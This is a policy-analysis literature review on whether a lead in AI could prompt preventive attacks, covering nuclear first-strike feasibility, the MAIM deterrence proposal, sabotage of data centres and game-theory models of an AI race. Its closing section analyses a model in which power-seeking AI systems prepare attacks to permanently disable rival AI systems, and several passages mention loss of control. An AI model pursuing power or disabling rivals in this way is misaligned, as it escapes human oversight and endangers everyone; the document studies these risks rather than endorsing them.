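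To escape this situation, the leader would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and the leader could not rehearse them against the real target. It could test parts of the strike and simulate the rest, but Fearon doubts that even AGI could tell whether the simulations were accurate.

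Modern AI's record of success gives some support to this point. Pruet and colleagues conclude from it that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, can solve any problem where success can be measured, given enough data and computing power. A disarming strike is close to the opposite case, because it happens once and there are no earlier results to learn from.

The defender can also deliberately make the attacker's problem harder. If a commander chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will let an outsider predict the choice. Decoys cost little compared with the weapons they imitate, and each one gives the attacker another target to identify or destroy. Fearon adds that missile defence would push rivals towards other means of delivery. American missile defence appears to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered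 torpedo.

Fearon concedes that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat most of these measures. He objects to arguments that allow AGI any power consistent with the laws of physics, because they leave nothing useful to say about policy. The objection is fair, but it does not settle which powers AGI would have. He concludes only that a reliable disarming strike is unlikely.

*What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a RAND working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, examines the constraints that physics and computational complexity place on AGI. Physics limits what sensors can detect. Seawater, for example, blocks radar almost completely, and a better algorithm cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor.

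According to Fearon, Geist concludes that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one. Sensor fusion means combining readings from many sensors into one picture. Geist's earlier book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) applies to it the idea of computational complexity, which concerns problems whose difficulty grows so fast with their size that more computing power barely helps. If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match their readings. With 20 objects, the number has 37 digits.

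The argument from complexity is weaker than the one from physics, because computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, and many of the 13 trillion matches would be obviously wrong. But approximate answers contain errors, and an attacker planning a disarming strike can tolerate almost none.

In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that even a 95% effective first strike would not let a state dominate its rival. Against an arsenal of 500 warheads, such a strike would leave 25. A single submarine can carry as many as 200, so if even one escaped, the attacker probably could not claim victory.

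The chance of complete success falls quickly as the number of targets rises. The table assumes that the attacker's chance of destroying each target is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 targets | All of 50 targets | All of 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Decoys add targets, so the attacker's odds are found further right in this table. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each target, a rival that adds 40 convincing decoys to its 10 launchers cuts the chance of complete success from 60% to 8%. In practice, the chances would not be independent, because a breakthrough in sensing might reveal every submarine at once, or an unexpected countermeasure might hide them all.

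Missile defence could stop some of the surviving weapons, but the chance of stopping all of them also falls as their number grows. If a defence had a 90% chance of stopping each missile and the rival launched 25 single-warhead missiles, the chance of stopping them all would be about 7%. A leader willing to lose a few cities might accept such odds, but Fearon can think of few circumstances in which any government would.

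Even if a system were perfect, a leader would have to trust it before ordering an attack. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and doubts that the president would believe it enough to attack. Winter-Levy adds that technological superiority does not always bring political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

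### Whether fast progress could outrun countermeasures

These arguments mostly assume that the rival has time to respond. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. If it does, a rival could be vulnerable for a period, even if it could eventually restore its deterrent. This could happen because AI advances very fast or because the rival's government responds slowly.

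Fearon similarly concedes that time lags could matter to whether conventional missile forces survive an AGI-assisted attack, and that having time to build and adjust would help the defender. He says that how quickly a state repairs a weakened nuclear deterrent would depend on many political and organisational circumstances, but he does not directly extend his point about time lags to nuclear forces. He also thinks shorter timelines could be more destabilising because governments might panic.

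Suppose the leader will be able to disarm its rival in month 18, and the rival needs 12 months to put countermeasures in place. If the rival notices the danger by month 6, it is never exposed. It is exposed for three months if it notices in month 9, and for a year if it notices only when the leader is ready.

The type of breakthrough affects when a rival would notice it. A rival would see work to fill the ocean with sensors or build a huge missile defence, but Winter-Levy warns that it might not notice a sudden improvement in how AI analyses existing intelligence. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, so better software could make mobile launchers much easier to find without any new hardware for China to see.

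Countermeasures also differ in how long they take. A state can cover roads with netting, build decoys or make its launchers drive faster without any advanced technology, but replacing a submarine fleet takes decades. A rival that relied on mobile launchers could therefore recover from a breakthrough much sooner than one that relied mainly on submarines.

The leader would also face delays, because it would need to test the new capability, change its plans and rehearse an attack without alerting the rival. If those delays were longer than the rival's, the period of vulnerability could pass before the leader could use it. An advantage that the rival could soon undo would not be a decisive strategic advantage unless the leader used it in time to make it permanent.

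A temporary advantage could still be dangerous. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is less likely than a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Such a crisis could lead to pre-emptive war, and a rival that knew its deterrent was temporarily weak would have more reason to fear an attack.

### Gaining power without a disarming strike

A lead in AI could also change the balance of power without removing anyone's nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank that also considers whether a state might use force to stop a rival's AGI, names five ways in which AGI could do this:

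- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend
- downstream political effects

CNAS stresses that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. A state with AGI would need to find tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and this might not always work. For example, economic growth would strengthen the leading state only as fast as companies adopted AGI.

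Loss of control differs from the other four because it could harm the leader itself. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leader being able to direct the AI it builds. If it could not, the first state to develop superintelligence might gain no advantage, and fear of the AI, rather than of the leader, could give its rival reason to attack.

These mechanisms would also make a threshold harder to recognise. A rival might see rising productivity, more effective propaganda and better weapons over several years, with no single event to react to. CNAS allows that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. In that case, each year of waiting would look tolerable to the rival, and it might fall far behind without ever deciding that it had to act.

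### When the rival's window would close

Aschenbrenner's account is consistent with either a short or a long window for preventive action. If superhuman AI could protect its own data centres as soon as it existed, the window would close within months of AI taking over AI research. If the leader had to build new weapons first, the window could stay open for years.

The table gives illustrative numbers for the different views. Its timeline starts when the leader's AI takes over AI research, which is assumed to be when the leader has a sufficient lead. The rival is assumed to recognise this after 3 months and to need 4 more to prepare an attack.

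| View | Closing date | Usable months |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, if superhuman AI can protect itself at once | Month 6 | None |
| *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, lower estimate | Month 24 | 17 |
| The same post, upper estimate | Month 60 | 53 |
| Fearon | None, because retaliation remains possible | No limit |

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that when the window for preventive action closes depends on how fast the rival adapts. If the rival keeps up, its deterrent survives and there is no deadline. If it falls behind, the window closes for a time but could reopen once countermeasures are in place, unless the leader has already used its advantage.

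If Fearon is right, a rival would have much less reason to attack and no deadline for doing so. The leader might still make its AI programme too well protected to destroy, but a rival that could always retaliate would have less need to destroy it and would do better to spend its money on submarines and decoys.

A rival government would have to act without knowing which view was right. If it believed Aschenbrenner's shortest timeline, it would conclude that it could not wait for clear evidence, and might start preparing an attack before AI had taken over AI research. In the first row of the table, it would have to start by month 2, a month before it recognised the danger.

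## Scenario analyses and policy arguments: would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

In a study for RAND, Burdette and Demelash think war over AGI is unlikely. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to AI dominance.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

The study's framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) lists in issue 430 of the AI newsletter *Import AI*: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes both war and excessive demands that the rival might make once it was stronger.

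The speed and duration of the shift matter as well as its size. The study finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages that stay with the state that gets there first. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight.

War is unlikely partly because leaders would have to hold several beliefs at once. According to the study, they might risk an attack if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and permanently, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies set on destroying them, that force could prevent it, and that an attack would not lead to a general war. If a government had an even chance of holding each belief, and the beliefs were independent, the chance of it holding all four would be one in sixteen. But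 the beliefs are probably correlated, since a government that thinks its rival wants to destroy it may also be quicker to believe that the rival's AI will be decisive.

Drawing on three scenarios, the study concludes that force is more likely to be used to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The 2025 working paper says this of preventive war, while the later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, says it of preventive attacks, which also include limited strikes.

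Applying the four variables to each kind of attack suggests why a monopolist would be readier to use force:

| Variable | Attack to prevent a rival's monopoly | Attack to preserve one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Leaders have to trust a forecast about AGI | Leaders already know what AGI can do |
| Chance of success | The attacker is behind and has weaker tools | The attacker can use AGI against a weaker programme |
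| Cost | The target can retaliate, perhaps with AGI's help | AGI may limit some kinds of retaliation |
| Inevitability of conflict | Leaders may fear the demands of a dominant rival | The leader may hope to get its way by coercion instead |

Only the last row favours restraint by the monopolist. Schub found statistically that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant state faces a weak but rising one, which is in line with the other three rows.

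The closest historical parallel is less alarming, because the United States let its four-year atomic monopoly end without a war. But it had no quick way to win, and AGI might provide one. An AGI monopoly might also be much shorter. If the present American lead of about seven months held, the leader would have only that long to choose and carry out a plan.

Clark sees a dilemma in the study's findings. If leaders attack because they believe in powerful AI, explaining how powerful it may become could make war more likely. But keeping them ignorant is also risky. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

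### MAIM and the rival's window

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a leader's bid for superintelligence would threaten its rival's survival whether or not the leader kept control of the AI, because the leader could dominate the rival with an AI it controlled, and an AI outside its control would be a danger to both.

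"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that a rival would act before the leader's AI is finished. The rival might covertly interfere with the leader's training of AI models or, at the extreme, physically attack its data centres. The paper expects that a leader that foresaw this would not try for dominance, and calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

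The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but a state with a secure second strike can retaliate after an attack, so its threat does not expire. The threat behind MAIM does expire, because a rival has to sabotage the leader's programme before the leader can protect it. A rival that saw this window closing would have to sabotage the programme or lose the chance to.

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, makes a related objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM is enforced by striking first.

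Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the case for MAIM into three claims. The first is that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI). The second is that China will therefore act to prevent this. The third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. If all three claims hold, the United States will not develop superintelligence on its own.

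Each claim depends on the ones before it, so moderate doubts about each add up. In the table, every claim has an illustrative 70% chance of being true if the earlier ones are.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not act | 21% |
| China acts and the United States presses on | 15% |
| China acts and the United States backs down | 34% |

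If the United States pressed on, sabotage might still stop it, but the two countries would by then be in open conflict. Greater Chinese alarm would make MAIM more likely to work, but also more likely to end in a confrontation. If China were more alarmed and the first two claims each had a 90% chance, the probability that the United States backs down would rise to 57%, and the probability that it presses on despite Chinese action would rise to 24%.

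### Whether a rival could tell when to act

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that it would be harder for a government to tell when to sabotage a rival's AI programme than to tell whether a nuclear weapon had hit one of its cities. Mazarr agrees, and expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps. Progress would also be uneven, and AI might become superhuman at some tasks years before it mastered biology or strategic decisions, where causes are harder to work out.

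Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how little one state can see of another's progress, especially in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American observers with a model that needed less computing power than they had thought necessary. Rendall and colleagues add that states cannot count AI systems the way they count planes and missiles, and that existing tests of AI's abilities are imprecise. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that its adversary had already compromised its computer systems. Each side could then believe it had a good chance of winning.

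Even fairly good monitoring could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is secretly making a bid for dominance, and that an intelligence service would detect nine in ten such bids but also mistake one in ten ordinary programmes for one. If the service raised the alarm, the chance that the bid was real would be only 32%, because an ordinary programme was far more likely to begin with. If the service mistook only one ordinary programme in a hundred for a bid, the chance would be 83%. Reducing false alarms would therefore make a mistaken attack much less likely.

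In their commentary on the MAIM proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine whether such a regime would be stable. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they expect each side to scrutinise the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and warn of a hair-trigger balance. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, because neither side would feel it had time to check.

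Mazarr also notes that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack. This objection applies if progress is so sudden that the rival has no time to act, while the lack of a threshold is a problem if progress is so gradual that the rival never sees a clear moment to act. MAIM has the best chance of working if progress is fast enough to alarm a rival but slow enough to let it respond, so its supporters need a reason to expect that speed.

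### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr and his colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This claim is more plausible for a Chinese attack on the continental United States than for an American attack on China, because the United States has more non-nuclear forces that can strike at long range.

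An attacker may also not need to hit hundreds of targets. Burdette and Demelash advise that, if AGI depends on very large data centres, governments should disperse, protect and duplicate them so that the programme does not rely on a few critical sites. That advice would be unnecessary if the programme were already widely dispersed. The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to achieve. Destroying a few sites might interrupt one training run, but cutting the leader's overall lead by even three months could require destroying half of its computing power.

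Repeated sabotage can delay a programme without stopping it. If a programme needs another 12 months of work and a rival's sabotage undoes three months of it every six months, the programme still finishes in month 18. The rival can stop it indefinitely only if each attack undoes at least as much work as the programme does between attacks. The rival would also have to keep finding ways in, even though the leader could repair the weakness that each attack exposed.

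The best-known case of sabotage short of war is Stuxnet, malware that damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran did not go to war over it, which supports the idea that states can sabotage each other's programmes without causing a major conflict. But Iran replaced the centrifuges within about a year, and its enrichment programme kept growing.

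A threat to go beyond covert sabotage against a nuclear-armed state may not be believable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. Training an AI model looks harmless because companies do it every day for commercial reasons. MAIM therefore involves a trade-off. Covert sabotage is a credible threat because it might not start a war, but it may achieve too little. A large physical attack might achieve more, but the leader has less reason to believe its rival would risk one.

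Rendall and colleagues do not rule out such a risk, however. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

So far, Mazarr sees little sign that either government thinks this way. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared.

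### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in September 2025, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that deterrence does not require perfect information or an exact threshold. Governments have always made decisions about nuclear weapons on incomplete intelligence, and the leading state may hold back if it merely suspects that its rival will act. They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research largely without people and each generation builds the next.

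An intelligence recursion is a better trigger than superintelligence because it would come earlier, while sabotage could still work. But it could happen gradually. Rendall and colleagues suggest that its early stages may already be visible in the large role AI coding agents play in AI engineering. Governments would have to decide how much automation was too much, and find out how much a rival's companies were doing.

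The argument that a leader can be deterred by mere suspicion depends on what it hopes to gain. Suppose success would be worth G to the leader, and being stopped would cost it C, compared with holding back. If the chance of being stopped is z, the leader goes ahead when

(1 − z)G > zC

It is therefore deterred only if z is above G/(G + C). If the gain from success is ten times the loss from failure, the rival has to make failure at least 91% likely. If the gain and loss are equal, the chance of failure only has to exceed 50%.

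This is a problem for MAIM because its proponents describe superintelligence as an overwhelming prize. A small chance of losing some equipment would not deter a leading state that agreed with them. The risk that sabotage might grow into a nuclear war could deter it, but MAIM's stability would then depend on the escalation its critics fear.

Hendrycks and Khoja can still reply that the alternatives are worse. Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI programmes better able to withstand an attack. MAIM's proponents do not expect threats to work alone, and combine them with efforts to stay competitive in AI and to keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

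### Whether the reasons for racing are also reasons for war

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the premises often used to justify an American race to superintelligence undermine the case for it. Those premises are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that China will pursue it anyway. If superintelligence would be decisive, and if states put their own survival first, then China has to treat an American bid for it as a threat to its survival. A stronger case for racing therefore gives China a stronger motive to attack before the race is over. They add that a race would also make loss of control more likely and would endanger liberal democracy.

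Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side does best if both hold back but fears that the other will not. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 8 because winning is dangerous, racing each other is worth 2, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If racing alone were worth 12, the state would race even if it were certain the other would hold back. People who disagree about whether to race may therefore disagree partly about how dangerous winning would be.

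The premises do not quite imply war, because an attack on a nuclear-armed leader could also destroy the attacker. A government that cared only about survival would compare the two dangers. Let x be the chance that the leader would destroy the rival's state if the rival waited, e the chance that an attack would remove this danger, and r the chance that the attack would lead to a nuclear war that the rival did not survive. The rival does better by attacking if

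r < ex/(1 − x + ex)

The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war that such a rival would accept.

| Danger from waiting (x) | Attack has a 5% chance of success | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 90% | 31% | 64% | 82% |

A rival would accept hardly any risk of nuclear war if it thought the danger from waiting was small, but a great deal if it was almost sure of destruction. To be that sure, it would have to believe both that superintelligence would be decisive and that the leader would use its advantage to destroy it, not just to win disputes. The second belief is the weakest step in the argument that racing leads to war, and the one the leader can do most to influence.

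Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who want to race for a decisive advantage. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring large economic benefits but thinks nuclear deterrence will survive, as Fearon does, can favour rapid development without giving a rival a reason for war. But the rival's government would have to share that view, and it could not be sure that the leading state held it too.

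Sarah Kreps argues instead, in *Racing Toward Clarity*, her chapter in RAND's collection on AGI, that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. A short race would spare governments years of uncertainty about who was ahead. If the leader's advantage then grew quickly enough, its rival could do little about it.

A poor chance of success would not by itself deter the rival from attacking. In the bottom row of the table, a rival whose attack had a 5% chance of working would still accept a 31% risk of nuclear war. Japan's leaders made a similar choice in 1941. A lead gained quickly makes an attack unlikely only if the rival notices it too late or has no way to affect the outcome.

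A rival that could not stop another state from extending its lead might also make its own forces more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that weaker states that were losing ground might be tempted to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known in the West as Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. Such a system strengthens deterrence, but it also creates more ways for an error to start a war.

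### Taiwan's chip industry

A conflict over AI might begin over Taiwan rather than with an attack on an AI programme. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen the existing tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

If China were falling behind, it might see some advantage in interrupting the supply of chips. American export controls already deny it many of the best ones, so a stoppage would hurt the United States more. But the effect would be slow, because the chips American companies had already installed would keep working. If those companies got no new chips and Chinese capacity doubled every year, China would need four years to close their sixteenfold lead in computing power.

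A stoppage would therefore be of little use to a rival that expected the lead to become decisive within months, but more useful to one that expected a contest lasting many years. Even then, the United States would probably expand chip production elsewhere, and China would lose chips and trade of its own. The value of Taiwan's factories also gives China a reason not to fight over the island, since a war could easily destroy them.

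Taiwan probably matters more as a place where a war might start for other reasons. Most past attacks on nuclear facilities took place during wars already under way. In 1964, President Johnson's advisers would consider bombing China's nuclear facilities only if the two countries were already at war. If the same pattern held for AI, data centres in both countries would be most at risk during a war over Taiwan. Attacking them then would not start a war, but it could still cause the existing one to turn nuclear.

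In a crisis over Taiwan, each side could misread the other's aims. If China blockaded the island for political reasons, American officials might think it was trying to cut off their supply of chips. Chinese leaders might see an American move to protect the chip factories as an attempt to lock in the US lead in AI. The less time either side thought it had, the harder it would be to correct these mistakes.

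### The American debate about strikes on Chinese data centres

In August 2026, the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* brought the question of force into public debate. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether this will happen. It follows American and Chinese choices through four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it.

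The summary of the CNAS report recommends that the US government use a scenario exercise to work out when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI programme. It does not recommend an attack. It also advises the government to prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and to set up diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

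Press accounts quote stronger passages. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the report's author, Jacob Stokes, discusses sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that this might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He describes physical attacks as the final and most dangerous option. "The leading state" could mean either the United States or China. TechRadar presents this list of options as a proposal to bomb China. It also says the report treats AGI as inevitable, which CNAS explicitly does not do.

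Stokes went further at an online event on 3 September, urging the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action, according to *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a report on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 that draws on the South China Morning Post. The report also quotes William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who replied that strikes based on how China might use its data centres in the future would be extremely reckless.

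Because the United States currently leads, Stokes imagines a surprise breakthrough that takes China to AGI first. The United States would then be attacking to prevent a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash think is the less likely reason for an attack. It would also be responding to a breakthrough that had, by definition, surprised its intelligence agencies.

The Chinese reaction was hostile. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that some of the ideas could become official policy. It argued that the global digital order would collapse if a government could call any supercomputer, chip plant or power grid a strategic threat. It also called the proposed attack a "preemptive strike", although an attack to stop China from developing AGI would be preventive. 华侨网 acknowledged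 that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but said that publicly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere.

Public discussion of strikes could make China more cautious, or it could persuade Chinese leaders to hide and protect their data centres. Concealment would make it harder for American agencies to tell an ordinary programme from a bid for dominance. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. If the chance of a secret Chinese bid were 1% instead of 5%, and monitoring were only as accurate as in the earlier example, with a 10% false-alarm rate, eleven out of twelve alarms would be false.

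## Game models and exercises of an AI race

Whether a state would sabotage a rival's AI programme depends on what it expects to gain from racing, holding back or attacking. Game theorists represent these expectations as payoffs and work out what rational players would do. Their models show only what follows from the payoffs, which may be unrealistic. Exercises show how a few participants reasoned when they played officials and argued about what to do in an invented crisis.

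### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B from adopting the technology later.

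If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or a conflict between great powers. A country gains by accelerating against a slower rival if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the left side is 2. The table gives the expected payoffs for a small and a large shared cost.

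| Choices | Payoffs if c is 1 | Payoffs if c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for the faster, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster, 1 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. Both then get 5, although they would have got 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, the race is a coordination game, in which each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 67% likely to do the same.

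Accelerating remains the best reply to an accelerating rival however large the loss c is, because in the model the full loss applies as soon as one country accelerates. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two accelerated programmes were more dangerous than one. This added danger seems plausible, and it would give the second country a reason not to accelerate.

A decisive strategic advantage would make the prize for coming first much larger. If A rose from 10 to 42, the left side of the condition would rise from 2 to 10, and mutual restraint would be stable only if the shared cost were above 10. In the model, the loser still benefits from AGI, but a state facing a decisive advantage might expect to be worse off than before. Making B negative would widen the gap between winning and losing without changing the formula.

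The countries start level, so the model does not directly show the effect of an existing lead. Suppose instead that one country would win 90% of the time if both went at the same pace. Accelerating could raise its chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.8 when A − B is 8. If the added danger amounts to a loss of 1, the leader would rather hold back. But a rival that could raise its own chance from 10% to 35% would gain 2 by accelerating, so it would start the race. The leader would then accelerate to regain its lost chance of winning, since the danger would already be there.

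In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The probability that it does not arrive in a given round is p. Until it arrives, both countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates, and this threat can keep both at the baseline pace.

In an example where c is 1, each country earns 1 per round if both hold back and 0.8 if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone earns 1.5 in that round.

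| Average wait for AGI | Value of continued restraint | Value of accelerating first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds (p = 0.9) | 15 | 13.03 | Restraint |
| Two rounds (p = 0.5) | 7 | 7.15 | Race |

The same two countries can therefore cooperate if AGI is far off but not if it is close. Abraham and colleagues keep p, the chance of AGI in each round, constant, but acknowledge that it might rise as the countries make progress. Restraint that was stable at first could then break down as AGI approached, and a country that foresaw the breakdown would have a reason to accelerate before it. The threat also works only if each country can tell when the other has sped up.

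Neither version of the model includes the option to attack. The model explains why two states might shorten the time before a lead becomes decisive, but not whether either would use force during that time.

### Root's model of mutual sabotage

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds sabotage to a game between the United States and China. The two economies grow fastest if both states cooperate. But if the game is played only once, each state does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage.

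In a hypothetical game between two states, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. A state that sabotages alone gets 4, and its victim gets 0. Each state therefore does better by sabotaging, whether its rival cooperates (4 instead of 3) or sabotages (1 instead of 0).

If failed operations, retaliation or the risk of escalation lowered the saboteur's payoff by more than 1, both comparisons would reverse and neither state would sabotage the other. Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war over AGI is unlikely is compatible with Root's result if governments think they can sabotage each other without starting a war. If they think sabotage would escalate, the payoffs in Root's game no longer describe their situation. Mazarr doubts whether either state could do enough damage without nuclear weapons, which also weakens the case for sabotage by lowering the expected gain.

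Hendrycks and colleagues intend MAIM as a threat of sabotage that nobody has to carry out. In a game with a single simultaneous move, neither state can wait to see what the other does, so the threat has no time to deter. An equilibrium in which both states sabotage each other is therefore closer to a failure of MAIM than to a confirmation of it.

Root then extends the game in three ways, and finds that each makes competition worse:

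- AGI might produce destabilising "wonder weapons".
- The two states might play repeatedly.
- Either might strike early, in what Root calls a pre-emptive strike.

The first extension fits the bargaining models, in which a larger expected shift in power makes war more likely. The second is more surprising, because repetition is the standard solution to a prisoner's dilemma and can sustain restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues. The second result and theirs can both be right. If damage from sabotage carries over between rounds, a state that strikes early leaves its victim less able to punish it later. Damage would probably carry over in an AI race, since a leader that loses months of work may not regain its lead.

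Shared dangers have the opposite effect. Root finds that the accumulated risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for the two states to cooperate on preventing AGI from spreading. In the made-up example, suppose these dangers lower both states' payoffs by 2 whenever either refuses to cooperate. A state that sabotaged alone would then get 2, less than the 3 it would get if both cooperated. Mutual sabotage would still be stable, because a state that stopped on its own would get −2 instead of −1. As in the RAND coordination game, each state would cooperate only if it believed the other would.

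Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. They disagree with Root about what racing, sabotage and disaster are worth to a government, a disagreement that game theory cannot settle.

### Attack time, defence time and lag

A third model concerns the polarity problem, which is whether powerful AI will leave one dominant actor or several. Its players are AI systems that seek power for themselves, but much of the reasoning about timing also applies to states.

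The first system to become capable enough prepares an attack that would permanently disable any undefended rival. The second reaches the same stage later and starts to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds if

attack time < defence time + lag

The model assumes that both systems need the same time to reach this stage, so that time cancels out. A faster takeoff therefore helps the leader only if it also changes the lag or the time needed for attack and defence.

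If the laggard attacks instead, the lag counts against it, and its attack succeeds only if

attack time + lag < defence time

Nobody knows these times exactly, but the model can turn estimates of them into probabilities. Suppose an attack takes 12 months to prepare on average, with a standard deviation of 4 months, and a defence takes 6 months, with a standard deviation of 3 months. If both times are independent and normally distributed, the chances of success are as follows.

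| Lag | Leader's attack succeeds | Laggard's attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 21% | 5% |
| 7 months | 58% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 88% | 0.02% |

The seven-month lead roughly matches the present American lead in AI models, but the other numbers are invented. A longer lead makes an attack by the leader much more likely to succeed and one by the laggard almost hopeless.

In a fuller version of the model, the systems weigh these chances against what they stand to gain or lose. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to the leader, leaving the laggard alone is worth 5, and a failed attack is worth 0. The leader attacks if it is more than 50% likely to succeed, which takes a lead of just over six months. If a failed attack instead brought nuclear retaliation worth −100, the leader would attack only if it were more than 95% likely to succeed, which takes a lead of about 14 and a half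 months.

The model's general prediction is that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty. A secure second strike is such a penalty, so the prediction applies better to AI systems than to nuclear powers.

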